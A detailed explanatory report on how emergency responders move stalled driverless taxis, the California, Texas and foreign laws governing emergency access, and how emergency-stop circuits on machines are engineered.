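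The Office of Senator Dave Cortese reported that the officer took 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. The Almanac gave no duration. Neither account gives separate times for reaching the car, making the call and driving away, so the 30-minute figure shows little about how quickly Waymo handed over the controls.

Software that would drive against freeway traffic whenever a stranger waved it on would be dangerous in almost any other situation. In a case like this one, it may therefore be best for a person to drive the car, provided they can take control quickly. Training alone did not ensure this. The fire district leading the response had attended a joint training with Waymo, but a highway patrol officer had to drive the car.

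### Responders at the wheel

TechCrunch counted at least six emergencies in which a responder took control of a Waymo, but its count stops at March 2026 and so omits the car that an officer moved at a gas explosion in June. Counts also depend on what "moving" a car means. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, testified that police had to help move Waymos at four or more junctions during the December 2025 blackout. Futurism reported that police helped by calling the company or a tow truck as well as by moving cars themselves. That may partly explain the gap between the city's figure and Waymo's count of two cars moved by responders.

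Tesla requires more than a phone call before it lets a responder drive one of its vehicles. Under its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), crews should first ask Tesla to move the vehicle remotely. If that fails, a responder may ask to drive it, but must be in uniform and ready to show a badge or official identification to a camera on the pillar between the front and rear doors. This check makes it harder for a thief to talk the company into handing over a car. It could also delay a firefighter in breathing apparatus who left their identification at the station, or a crew working in smoke that obscures the camera.

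Once in the seat, the responder presses the brake pedal to wake the Model Y. The gear selector is a strip on the touchscreen, and there is a second selector overhead. In Drive, the car stays still until the driver presses the accelerator, so someone used to other automatics may think it has not responded. Tesla recommends that responders who have never driven one of its cars learn the controls beforehand. Nobody can drive the car if the airbags have deployed.

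Motional has a simpler first step, a red button inside its Ioniq 5 that disables autonomous mode. An icon disappears from the main display to confirm that the mode is off. But vehicles and procedures differ between companies, so knowing where that button is does not help an officer in another company's car. Police officials from Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco raised these differences with PERF, an American police research organisation.

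### Pushing in neutral

Before pushing a stalled Tesla, the crew has to ask the company to shift the car to neutral or put it in Tow Mode, which lets the wheels roll. A responder who already has the controls can instead turn on Tow Mode from the touchscreen.

The precaution matters because the rear motor can generate electricity when the wheels turn. Tesla warns that pushing the car in any other state can overheat the motor and may shock someone if electrical parts are exposed, even after a firefighter has cut the loop that isolates the battery.

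Tow Mode also needs low-voltage power. If that power fails, or the car rolls faster than 5 mph, the parking brake comes on. This helps on a slope, where a car weighing a couple of tonnes could roll away from the people pushing it. But a crew that has shut off all the power to make the car safe can no longer push it.

Tesla allows pushing only over a very short distance. For winching the car onto a truck or pulling it out of a parking space, Tesla sets limits of 3 mph and 30 feet (about 10 metres). That distance may be enough to open a lane for a fire engine, but it is not enough to clear a street.

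### Technicians and tow trucks

A company technician knows the vehicle and can take over the work completely, but has to travel to it, and the road closures and traffic that strand a car also slow the technician. During the San Francisco blackout, city staff called about a disabled Waymo car and were still asking 27 minutes later when a field crew would arrive.

For that reason, a California Assembly committee's June 2026 analysis called fixed arrival times for technicians unreasonable. No company can guarantee that a technician will cross Los Angeles in 30 minutes on any single trip. The objection is weaker for a whole fleet, because the company decides how many technicians to employ and where to station them. Requiring most trips, rather than all of them, to meet a time limit would allow for occasional delays such as a crash on the way.

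Tow trucks have to get through the same traffic, and the kind police normally use may be the wrong one. Waymo warns against towing its Jaguar on all four wheels or with one end lifted, because either can cause serious damage. It says the car should be carried on a flatbed, with the steering unlocked and the key inside. The tow operator must also release the transmission from Park. Tesla requires all four wheels to be off the ground, because a spinning wheel can overheat the motor and, in rare cases, ignite nearby parts.

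The crew also needs a suitable place to store a burnt car. Tesla wants it kept at least 50 feet from other vehicles and buildings in case the battery reignites.

The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported that unexpected stops by Cruise's cars lasted from minutes to hours. There is no comparable public range for Waymo's cars.

### Vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals

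A responder cannot drive a Zoox taxi, even with the company's permission. Instead, the taxi can move itself with guidance from remote staff. Because its two ends are alike, it can leave a blocked street in either direction without turning round. Zoox's staff can also play a recorded warning through the outside speakers that the taxi is about to move.

If the taxi cannot move under its own power, Zoox says that it must be towed. Putting it in neutral does not let it roll, because even the company's staff at the scene cannot release the electronic parking brake. The tow crew straps a winch to one end of the 2,650 kg taxi and places a wheel skate under each tyre. The skates let the taxi roll while its wheels are locked, so the winch can pull it onto a flatbed.

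Few police cars or fire engines are likely to carry four wheel skates. If no Zoox staff are there, the company accepts that a crew may move the taxi with push bumpers, the reinforced bars on the front of many American patrol cars, although this may damage the sensors. With the brake on, this presumably means pushing the taxi along on locked tyres. That would be hard on the vehicle, but it is probably the only quick option left if an ambulance is waiting behind it.

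Tesla's Cybercab, unlike the Zoox taxi, can go into neutral. The Cybercab was already carrying passengers in limited areas of Austin when Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* covered the company's instructions. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) tells crews to get the company's help before pushing one. Crews need the same identification and low-voltage power as for the Model Y, and the parking brake also comes on above 5 mph.

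Steering a stalled car while moving it is awkward. Tesla tells tow crews to turn the front tyres by hand if they need to line the car up, and Gizmodo took this to be how a crew would steer while pushing. Nobody should have their hands on a tyre while colleagues are moving the car, so the crew would have to stop, turn the tyres, stand clear and push again, which makes a tight turn slow.

Gizmodo also quoted Tesla about moving an operable Cybercab with "onboard vehicle controls". The June 2026 guide describes no such controls for the standard model, although some test versions have a steering wheel and pedals.

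If a vehicle has no steering wheel, shifting it into neutral is enough to clear one lane, provided the power works and the company answers. Towing can remove almost any vehicle, but it takes far too long for a crew on its way to a cardiac arrest.

### Passengers still aboard

Passengers usually know less about a stoppage than the company does. Michele Riva, an AI engineer, was a minute from his destination when his Waymo stopped without warning at a crowded junction during the San Francisco blackout. He told Fortune (2025) that he stayed in the car for a couple of minutes "just to see".

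Passengers can also interrupt a move without meaning to. An open door stops a Waymo from driving itself, and a Tesla is designed to park if a passenger's seat belt comes undone. A frightened passenger who tries to get out could therefore leave the car stuck halfway across the lane the crew is trying to clear.

The crew should look inside or ask the company who is aboard, then decide what any passengers will do before moving the vehicle. If the vehicle is beside a pavement, getting them out first is usually simplest. On Interstate 280, leaving the passenger on foot near a spreading fire would have been worse than driving away with them in the back.

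### Who should do the work

Carroll complained that San Francisco's responders were acting as "roadside assistance" for Waymo. At the city's March 2026 hearing, officials argued that the city was not responsible for removing the cars. Waymo's representatives acknowledged that position, and SFCTA recorded that both sides agreed the company relied too much on responders.

Cities also object to the cost. Writing for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that taxpayers should not pay to move stalled cars. Training also takes time that responders could spend on other work. Austin, for example, trains its responders to troubleshoot driverless vehicles (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

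But responders also want more control over the cars. Associations representing California's highway patrol officers, police chiefs and firefighters supported Cortese's bill, which would let a responder at the scene have a vehicle disabled.

The two demands are compatible. Most stranded cars only hold up traffic, and the company can send someone to collect them, as Waymo did for nearly all the cars it retrieved during the blackout. But when one of the few that block an ambulance has to be moved, the person standing beside it should be able to move it, even if that is officially someone else's job.

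The risk is that a company could employ fewer technicians because responders can move its cars. The public could spot this if the company published how often responders move its cars and how long its own crews take to arrive.

### If a responder crashes the car

British guidance makes responders liable while they have manual control, but liability is less clear in the United States. Waymo's guide does not cover who pays if a responder damages the car. Tesla disclaims responsibility for any damage during transport, including from dollies or skates, and its instructions for driving the car do not cover liability for a crash.

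Responsibility for a crash would depend largely on who was in control at the moment of impact. After the Redwood City fire, a highway patrol spokesperson said that the Waymo was never in autonomous mode while it was going the wrong way. Waymo logs every exchange between its remote staff and a car, so it should be able to show when it released the controls. But Waymo holds that log and would be a party to the dispute. Before driving off, an officer with a body camera can make an independent record by asking the remote staff to say aloud that the car is in manual mode.

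A police force that is unsure of its liability may tell its officers not to drive the cars, which would leave them waiting for a technician or a tow truck. Forces and companies could avoid this by agreeing in writing, before the service opens, who would pay any claims.

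## Laws on emergency access and their enforcement

A city can ask a company to sign an agreement on emergency access, but the company can refuse unless a law requires it to cooperate. California has the most detailed law in the United States. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, the duties in a 2024 act began in July 2026, and another act, SB 1246, takes effect in July 2028.

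### California's duties since July 2026

The 2024 act, listed by CalMatters as AB 1777, created section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which also contains the two-minute rule on geofencing messages. In FindLaw's copy, the section requires a company whose vehicles run with no human operator aboard to provide:

- a free telephone line for emergency officials, open whenever one of its vehicles is on a public road and answered within 30 seconds
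- a two-way voice device on each vehicle, through which an official nearby can reach a person within 30 seconds
- remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- access to the manual override for police and firefighters in an emergency, if the vehicle has one, and training in its use.

The 30-second limit covers only the wait for a person to answer the hotline. A company could answer in ten seconds, take half an hour to move the car, and still meet the deadline. But the rule should prevent some of the long holds that occurred during the San Francisco blackout. A recorded message would not count, because whoever answers must know the situation of all the company's vehicles on the road.

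The section lists three abilities for remote staff but joins them with "or", so a company could argue that one is enough. Staff who can only immobilise a car could not clear the way for an ambulance stuck behind it.

Paramedics count as emergency officials, so they can use the hotline and the voice device, but the section gives override access only to "law enforcement and firefighters". A paramedic alone with a blocked ambulance would need the company's permission or a police officer's help.

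A commercial truck of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more does not need a voice device, and its maker does not have to give responders access to an override, but the hotline and geofencing duties still apply. The section lets the DMV write its own requirements for trucks in consultation with the Highway Patrol.

The DMV's rules of April 2026 allowed heavy driverless trucks on California's roads for the first time. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a truck must keep to specified routes, but its remote staff must follow a responder's directions when those routes require a detour. If the detour breaks a height, length or weight limit, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can get through. When an officer is clearing a freeway, a truck may therefore park instead of following the cars in front.

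### Permits, restrictions and notices

Section 38751 sets no fine. Its main sanction is that the DMV cannot renew, reinstate or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies full compliance. The renewal condition gives the department little leverage over commercial services, because under its own rules a deployment permit lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the company surrenders it. The expansion condition gives the department much more leverage, because a company has to apply again whenever it adds a new area, vehicle model or type of road, and a fast-growing company does this often.

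However, the certification form covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so a truck company does not have to certify that it runs the hotline that section 38751 requires.

Before April 2026, the DMV could punish a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). A regulator with only these penalties may hesitate to use them over a few blocked streets. The new rules let the department cut a company's fleet, area or hours, bar it from driving on certain roads or in certain weather, or require a person in the vehicle. The department's November order keeping Waymo off the freeways is one such restriction.

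An ordinary suspension requires 30 days' notice, and the company can ask for a hearing first. If the department finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the order stays in force in the meantime.

Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration documents or hands it to the company's technician. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority.

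The rules attach no fine to these notices, although the California DMV's announcement described a power to "cite" companies and some press reports called the notices tickets. A company whose car fails to yield to a fire engine has to forward a form, whereas a human driver would face a fine. The notice may still have more serious consequences for the company than a fine would, because the department can use it to demand information, and a pattern of violations could lead to a restriction. Firefighters and paramedics cannot issue notices themselves, so they need a police officer to witness the violation.

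Companies must also report immobilised vehicles to the DMV every quarter. These reports should eventually provide some of the data San Francisco lacked in 2023.

### SB 1246 and its 30-minute clock

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. The act, including its penalties, takes effect on 1 July 2028, so no city can sue under it before then.

From that date, a company must send a local incident technician immediately when an emergency official asks for one, or when it learns that one of its vehicles is blocking traffic or emergency access. Parking and traffic enforcement staff can also request one. The technician must be authorized and able to move or tow the vehicle. Until that date, according to Conklin, state law does not require companies to help at the scene.

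A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The headline and summary of IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) leave out the request, which makes the law look stricter than it is.

Crews have a good reason to ask for a technician in their first call, even if they expect to move the car some other way, because the company's 30-minute deadline starts with that request. Suppose a taxi stalls in front of an ambulance at 5 p.m., and the crew tries hand signals and then the hotline before asking for a technician at 5:12. The company faces the penalty only if the car is still in the way after 5:42, when the ambulance has been delayed 42 minutes.

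The company can also face a penalty of up to $5,000 each time it fails to send a technician immediately. These penalties could add up to more than those for obstruction. In the San Francisco blackout, the fire department recorded three obstructions of its crews, for which a court could have imposed at most $30,000. About 64 of Waymo's stops ended with somebody having to retrieve or move the car. If Waymo had failed to send a technician immediately in all of those cases, the maximum would have been about $320,000.

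Only a city attorney or county counsel can bring these cases, and the money goes to the city or county. The court must consider whether the violation was isolated and how serious its consequences were, and it may also consider events beyond the company's control. A company would probably cite gridlock in most cases.

Several other duties address the blackout more directly. Companies must reserve enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect to run at once. They must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call, unless the phone network has failed. The weakness is that each company estimates its own maximum, and Waymo's estimate before December 2025 would presumably have been too low.

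In a "fleetwide" failure, the company must immediately tell local dispatchers where its affected vehicles are and what state they are in. San Francisco still lacks this information about the blackout. But the act defines a fleetwide failure as one arising from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared system. A company could argue that a blackout doesn't qualify because it starts at a substation, not in the company's software. The city would have the stronger case when cars stall because they are all waiting for the same remote staff. Its case would be weaker for the gridlock of 4 July 2026, which began with crowds and closed roads.

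Companies will also have to give the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times and of requests from emergency officials. The DMV must publish summaries for each company, so the public could compare for the first time how long companies take to reach a stalled car.

### Whether an override is mandatory

SB 1246 requires a commercial vehicle to have remote controls if it lacks manual driving controls and an override that people at the scene can use to disable it, but does not require the override itself. The company's remote staff must be able to put such a vehicle in neutral so that an official can move it, make it move as the official directs, or turn it off and keep it stationary until an official says otherwise. The DMV cannot allow a vehicle that fails this requirement to operate commercially on the road.

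Shifting the vehicle to neutral remotely is therefore enough, and the "or" suggests that any one of the three abilities would be enough. Zoox's taxi does not roll in neutral because its parking brake stays on, but Zoox could instead rely on guiding the taxi remotely or turning it off. If the taxi then could not leave the lane, the company would have to send a technician or a tow truck immediately.

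The remote option also depends on the phone network, whereas a switch in the cab would work without it.

Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter, and some online summaries still describe them. In October 2026, the legislation tracker GovBuddy showed a summary that included a staffing ratio and a mandatory override. The signed text, displayed directly below it, contains neither. Senator Dave Cortese's May 2026 press release, *No Driver, No Oversight?*, describes a version in which a company contact would be at the scene within ten minutes. A California Senate floor analysis describes another version, with a 20-minute limit.

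| Subject | Earlier versions | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least one for every three passenger vehicles, later one for every five | No ratio |
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes; in another version, within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time | The DMV must adopt guidelines on reasonable times by July 2028 |
| Manual override | On every commercial driverless vehicle | Not required; remote control is an alternative |
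| Blocked lanes in general | Clear within 5 minutes if the vehicle can drive, or 30 if it needs a crew | No fixed limit |
| Location and licence | Remote staff in the United States with California licences | Remote drivers only; in the United States, with a licence valid in California |

The last change was a large concession because the binding section requires only remote drivers to be in the United States, while the act's own findings state that anyone who gives vehicles "remote input" must be there. Waymo's staff in the Philippines are remote assistants, so they can keep working from there.

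### The case for and against SB 1246

SEIU, a large service workers' union, sponsored the bill. The union argued that the blackout showed the existing rules were inadequate for the number of cars already on the road, and that stricter standards would prevent delays for responders. Associations of highway patrol officers and firefighters also supported the bill. Cortese, its author, argued that crews had no time to wait for understaffed remote teams.

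The union was also concerned about jobs. SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* shows gig workers rallying for the bill, and SEIU told legislators that if driverless cars replace human drivers, the new remote jobs should be in the United States. This concern explains some provisions that had little to do with emergencies, since a remote assistant in Ohio without a California licence could answer a San Francisco firefighter just as well. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the blackout.

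The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, opposed the bill's April version in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). It objected that the bill would disrupt two years of work on the DMV's rules before anyone had seen how the rules worked in practice. It also wanted the state to specify results instead of methods, because a staffing ratio ignores how often the vehicles request help and a ten-minute arrival rule ignores distance and traffic.

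The objection to the ratio is convincing, because staffing that is ample on an ordinary day can be far too low in a blackout. Research by Bogg and Birrell, cited by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, found that people supervised best with five vehicles each and could cope with up to nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to intervene unnecessarily. But the participants watched vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's staff answer requests, so the research does not provide a suitable ratio for Waymo either.

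The argument against setting any arrival time is weaker, because the Senate's 20-minute version already allowed for bad traffic in one case out of ten. The signed act leaves the times to DMV guidelines and sets no separate penalty for missing them. A technician could therefore set off immediately and arrive very late, and the company would pay no penalty unless the vehicle was obstructing an emergency.

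Under SB 1246, a contractor that supplies technicians must generally employ at least 50 of them. In *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called this number seemingly arbitrary and warned that it could rule out a small tow company that was closer. The final text also accepts tow operators that already have arrangements with the police or a transport agency, which probably solves most of the problem.

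The industry's request to wait for the 2026 rules became much less persuasive once legislators delayed the act to July 2028. By then the state will have two years of experience with the 30-second hotline and, if the act proves unnecessary, can amend it.

### What federal law leaves to the states

American states license drivers and regulate traffic, while the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles. When a federal standard is in effect, the federal vehicle safety act overrides, or preempts, any state standard that covers the same aspect of a vehicle's performance but is not identical.

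A state can fairly safely require company staff to answer a telephone within 30 seconds, because that rule regulates how the company operates. Requiring a particular switch in every car is more open to legal challenge, because vehicle design is mainly a federal matter. For that reason, the Transportation Committee doubted whether the Highway Patrol could approve override designs, as an earlier version of SB 1246 proposed. Lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, have similar doubts about the requirements in California's April rules for an emergency voice device and a cabin light that shows the car is driving itself.

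The argument that federal law preempts these rules is limited for now, since there appears to be no federal standard on how a responder reaches or overrides a driverless vehicle. But a court can also strike down a state rule that obstructs a federal policy. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. A company could try the same argument if NHTSA decided to let manufacturers choose the method of emergency access.

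SB 1246's remote-control requirement is partly a rule about staff and partly a rule about vehicle design. It is worded as something staff must be able to do, but a car can shift into neutral on a remote command only if its maker designed it to.

NHTSA is preparing national performance standards. If they cover emergency access, states will have to match them exactly, even where a state's own rule is stronger. Congress could limit states' authority more broadly. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design or performance of driverless vehicles, but the Senate never passed it.

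Federal law already gives NHTSA one strong tool, the power to order a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect. A recall works for a car that drives into smoke, but it is less useful when a company doesn't answer responders' calls. The agency's July 2026 letter to developers created no new duties. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act is still a bill and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

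### Texas

Texas relies much more on companies' own plans. Since May 2026, a 2025 act, SB 2807, has required companies to get authorisation from the state motor vehicle department to run driverless vehicles commercially. The company must file a plan explaining how responders can contact a specialist who is available while the vehicles operate, tell whether a vehicle is driving itself, and remove it from the road. The department can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

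The act sets no deadline for answering a call, and Texas has no counterpart to California's $10,000 penalty. Texas has also barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017. This helps explain why Austin's council could only ask Waymo for commitments after the March shooting, and why Waymo could decline to attend the meeting. California's cities have limited powers too. A 2024 bill that would have required robotaxi companies to get local permission failed in committee, so cities will benefit from the right to sue under SB 1246.

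### Germany, Britain and China

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a human who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the people inside and take steps to keep traffic safe. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the state authority approves the area where it runs.

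A German officer therefore knows that a supervisor has the legal duty and the technical means to switch the vehicle off, but the officer still has to reach the supervisor. The supervisor also approves manoeuvres rather than steering, so the vehicle can stay stuck if the software can't find a way out, as with American remote assistants.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two companies, although one firm can fill both roles. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator is responsible for journeys in which nobody aboard is in charge. Much of the detail of the operator's duties depends on regulations. Regulators can issue compliance notices, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also covers police stopping and seizing vehicles. The government plans to bring the full system into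 force in the second half of 2027. Until then, services run under the pilot scheme, whose permits require consultation with emergency services.

China has the staffing ratio that California dropped. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued guidelines that let fully driverless taxis use remote safety officers, with the city government's consent, if there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. The ratio provides spare staff when many cars stall, but it does not ensure that a call from police reaches a safety officer. Cities add their own rules on testing and operation, so an operator's duties in an emergency can differ between Shenzhen and Beijing.

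The UN rules approved in June 2026 will not remove these differences. The forum that adopted them works through two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, members including Britain, Japan and the European Union recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which each country has to write the agreed rules into its own law. The rules also mainly cover vehicle approval and how manufacturers manage safety, so national law will probably still determine how fast a company has to answer the police.

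### Robots that do not use the road

California's emergency-access duties apply to companies that hold DMV testing or deployment permits. Small sidewalk delivery robots usually operate under city permits, so their makers are not required by statute to run a hotline that answers within 30 seconds.

Many American states have separate laws for delivery robots. These laws typically limit the robot's weight and speed, make it yield to pedestrians, and require a label with contact information, insurance, and brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop. The robot's software or remote operator controls those brakes, and a firefighter standing beside the robot may have no way to apply them.

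Walking robots and humanoids fall mostly under general product-safety and workplace law. In Europe, machinery law requires emergency stops on most machines, but it was written more for users and workers than for passers-by. Police can usually remove an object that blocks a road or pavement under their ordinary powers, but those powers do not oblige the manufacturer to tell officers how to switch a robot off or whether it will fall over.

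## How emergency stops on machines are engineered

An emergency stop is a control that anyone nearby can use to halt a machine's hazardous motion. On factory machines it is usually a red button on a yellow background, and pressing it requires no phone call or password. Driverless taxis rarely have one on the outside, although it would seem to address many of the complaints from emergency crews.

### What the standards require

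Four international standards cover most of the subject.

- ISO 13850 sets out what an emergency stop must do. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which has been under periodic review since October 2025.
- IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines, including the ways in which a machine can stop. IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition with a 2021 amendment, and a seventh edition is in draft.
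- ISO 13849-1, revised in 2023, covers the reliability of safety circuits.
- ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, including robots that share a workspace with people.

Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop overrides everything else the machine is doing and stays in force until someone resets it by hand. The person pressing the button must not have to think about the consequences first. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should be able to hit the button immediately, so the designer has to work out in advance how to stop the machine without creating a new danger.

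Under the standard, the button is only a backup and cannot replace guards or other protection. ISO adds that it does not count as a way to prevent an unexpected start, presumably because somebody else could reset it. A factory worker who climbs into a machine normally locks off its power as well. For the same reason, a paramedic should not crawl under a vehicle just because someone has pressed a stop button.

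### From the button to the brakes

A typical circuit for a factory machine works like this:

1. Somebody pushes the button, which locks in the pressed position. Letting go of it does not restart the machine.
2. The push forces apart a pair of electrical contacts. Current flows through these contacts whenever the machine is free to run, and the machine stops when the current stops. A cut wire has the same effect as a push, so this common fault halts the machine instead of disabling the button.
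3. The same push opens a second pair of contacts on a separate circuit. If a short circuit has disabled one, the other still works.
4. A safety relay, a device built for this one job, compares the two circuits. If only one opens, the relay stops the machine and prevents a restart until someone fixes the fault.
5. The relay opens two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches placed one after the other in the motor's power line. Either can cut the power alone, so the motor still stops if the other has welded shut.
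6. The brakes engage. On many machines, springs push the brakes on and electricity holds them off, so losing power applies them.
7. Someone checks the machine, releases the button and resets the circuit. The reset must not start the machine, which needs a separate command.

The reset circuit has to detect a change in the reset signal, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's statutory accident insurers. If the circuit only checked that the signal was present, a worker could tape the reset button down, and the machine would be ready to run again as soon as anyone released the emergency stop.

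On newer machines, a programmable safety controller often replaces the relay. The motor's electronics can replace the contactors, using a function called safe torque off, which blocks the current that turns the motor.

### Stop categories

Cutting power immediately is not always the best way to stop a machine, so IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them. The machines in this table are examples.

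| Category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | A conveyor belt, which friction soon brings to rest |
| 1 | It stays on while the motors slow the machine, then goes off | A lathe with a heavy spinning chuck |
| 2 | It stays on during the stop and afterwards | A robot arm holding its position while a worker loads a part |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to the standard as excerpted in a manual by the motor maker JVL. Category 2 is unsuitable because the motor still has power and could move the machine again.

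Category 1 often stops a machine faster than category 0. Without power, the lathe's chuck might spin for many seconds, whereas its motor could brake it in one or two. The trade magazine Control Design, which describes the same three categories in the American standard NFPA 79, recommends category 1 for emergency stops because they need to be quick.

A moving car would also need a category 1 stop. If a button only cut power to the drive motor, the car would coast, so the button would have to apply the brakes as well.

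### How far a machine travels before it stops

A machine keeps moving at full speed while the stop signal passes through the circuit, and then it slows down. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay and *a* the rate of braking, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking. A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, travels

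d = 2 × 0.2 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres

At twice the speed, it travels 4.8 metres, more than three times as far, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The person in danger may be moving too. ISO 13855, the standard for placing sensors that trigger a stop, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers 1.9 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot in the example takes to stop. If the two are heading towards each other, they need to be more than 3.3 metres apart when the stop begins. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens test cell that allowed for both movements by limiting the robot's speed and where it could walk.

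### Why the circuit is separate from the planning software

An emergency stop circuit acts directly on the machine's power and brakes because the software that plans its motion may well be the cause of the emergency. If the stop command had to pass through that software, a crashed or frozen program could block it.

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt et al., 2025) describes a 50 kg tracked rescue robot built this way. A separate circuit board controls power to the motors. Buttons on the robot's arm are wired directly to the power switches, so the buttons still work if the board's processor fails.

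Keeping the circuit simple also makes its failures easier to predict. An engineer can list the ways a relay might fail and estimate how often each one happens, but nobody can do this for a large neural network. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for safety software that uses artificial intelligence, so an engineer would find little help there in showing that a learned system in the stop circuit was reliable enough.

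A separate stop circuit also suits vehicles whose software changes often. When Zoox updated the software on its whole fleet after one of its cars drove into smoke, a stop circuit that the update could not alter would not have needed full retesting.

However, a simple circuit cannot detect whether the machine is in a good place to stop. A lathe stays where it is, so its designer can decide this in advance, but a taxi might be in a car park or on a railway crossing when somebody presses the button. Keeping the stop circuit separate from the control software also fails for a humanoid robot, which needs its software and motors to stay upright.

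### What a performance level means

ISO 13849-1 assigns each safety function a performance level from a to e, with e the most reliable. The level depends mainly on the average rate of dangerous failures, which are those that would prevent the machine from stopping when somebody pressed the button. Faults that stop the machine unnecessarily do not count as dangerous failures.

The rates below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts them into running time.

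| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Ten thousand hours is about 14 months of continuous running.

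An engineer calculates a circuit's rate of dangerous failures by adding up the rates for its parts. In a Siemens example that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the button contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5.0 and the two contactors 1.45. The total is about 7.4, or one dangerous failure in roughly 135 million hours, slightly better than the band for level e. About two-thirds of the risk comes from the controller's electronics.

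Such low rates depend on the circuit checking itself for faults. The Siemens circuit detects at least 99% of dangerous faults in its button and contactors. *ISO 13849-1:2023*, an online guide to the standard, gives the example of a duplicated button circuit that detects between 90% and 99% of dangerous faults and reaches performance level d.

The difference between levels matters more for a fleet than for a single machine. Suppose 3,000 taxis, each with a stop button, run day and night for a year, for a total of about 26 million hours. At the highest failure rate allowed for level d, about 26 buttons would fail that year. At the rate in the Siemens example, about one would fail every five years.

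These calculations cover only faults in the equipment, so a button can be rated level e even if nobody can reach it. ISO 13849-1 is also meant for safety functions that people use more than once a year, and the button on any one taxi might go unpressed for much longer. For functions that people use less often, the standard refers designers to IEC 61508, a broader set of standards.

### Wireless stops

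A mobile robot may be too far away or too dangerous for anyone to reach a button on its body. Its operators can instead carry a radio transmitter with a stop button, but the radio message can get lost.

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes how a remote emergency stop can fail. During early tests, a robot could move out of range just before the stop command arrived. Its motor controller then kept executing the last command it had received, so the robot kept moving.

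The usual remedy is a heartbeat signal. The transmitter sends a short message many times a second, and the robot stops if none arrives within a set time, called the watchdog interval. In factories, the messages typically come every 4 to 8 milliseconds and the watchdog interval is under 30 milliseconds, according to *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018). Athena's transmitter sends 20 messages a second, and the robot cuts its motor power after 300 milliseconds without one. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, it could travel 45 centimetres before it began to slow.

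A shorter interval reduces that distance but causes more nuisance stops, in which the machine halts although nothing is wrong. If a radio sends 20 messages a second and loses 1% of them at random, a robot that stops after one lost message will stop every five seconds on average. A robot that waits for five losses in a row will stop about once in 16 years. Real radios do worse, because a wall or a passing lorry can block many messages in a row.

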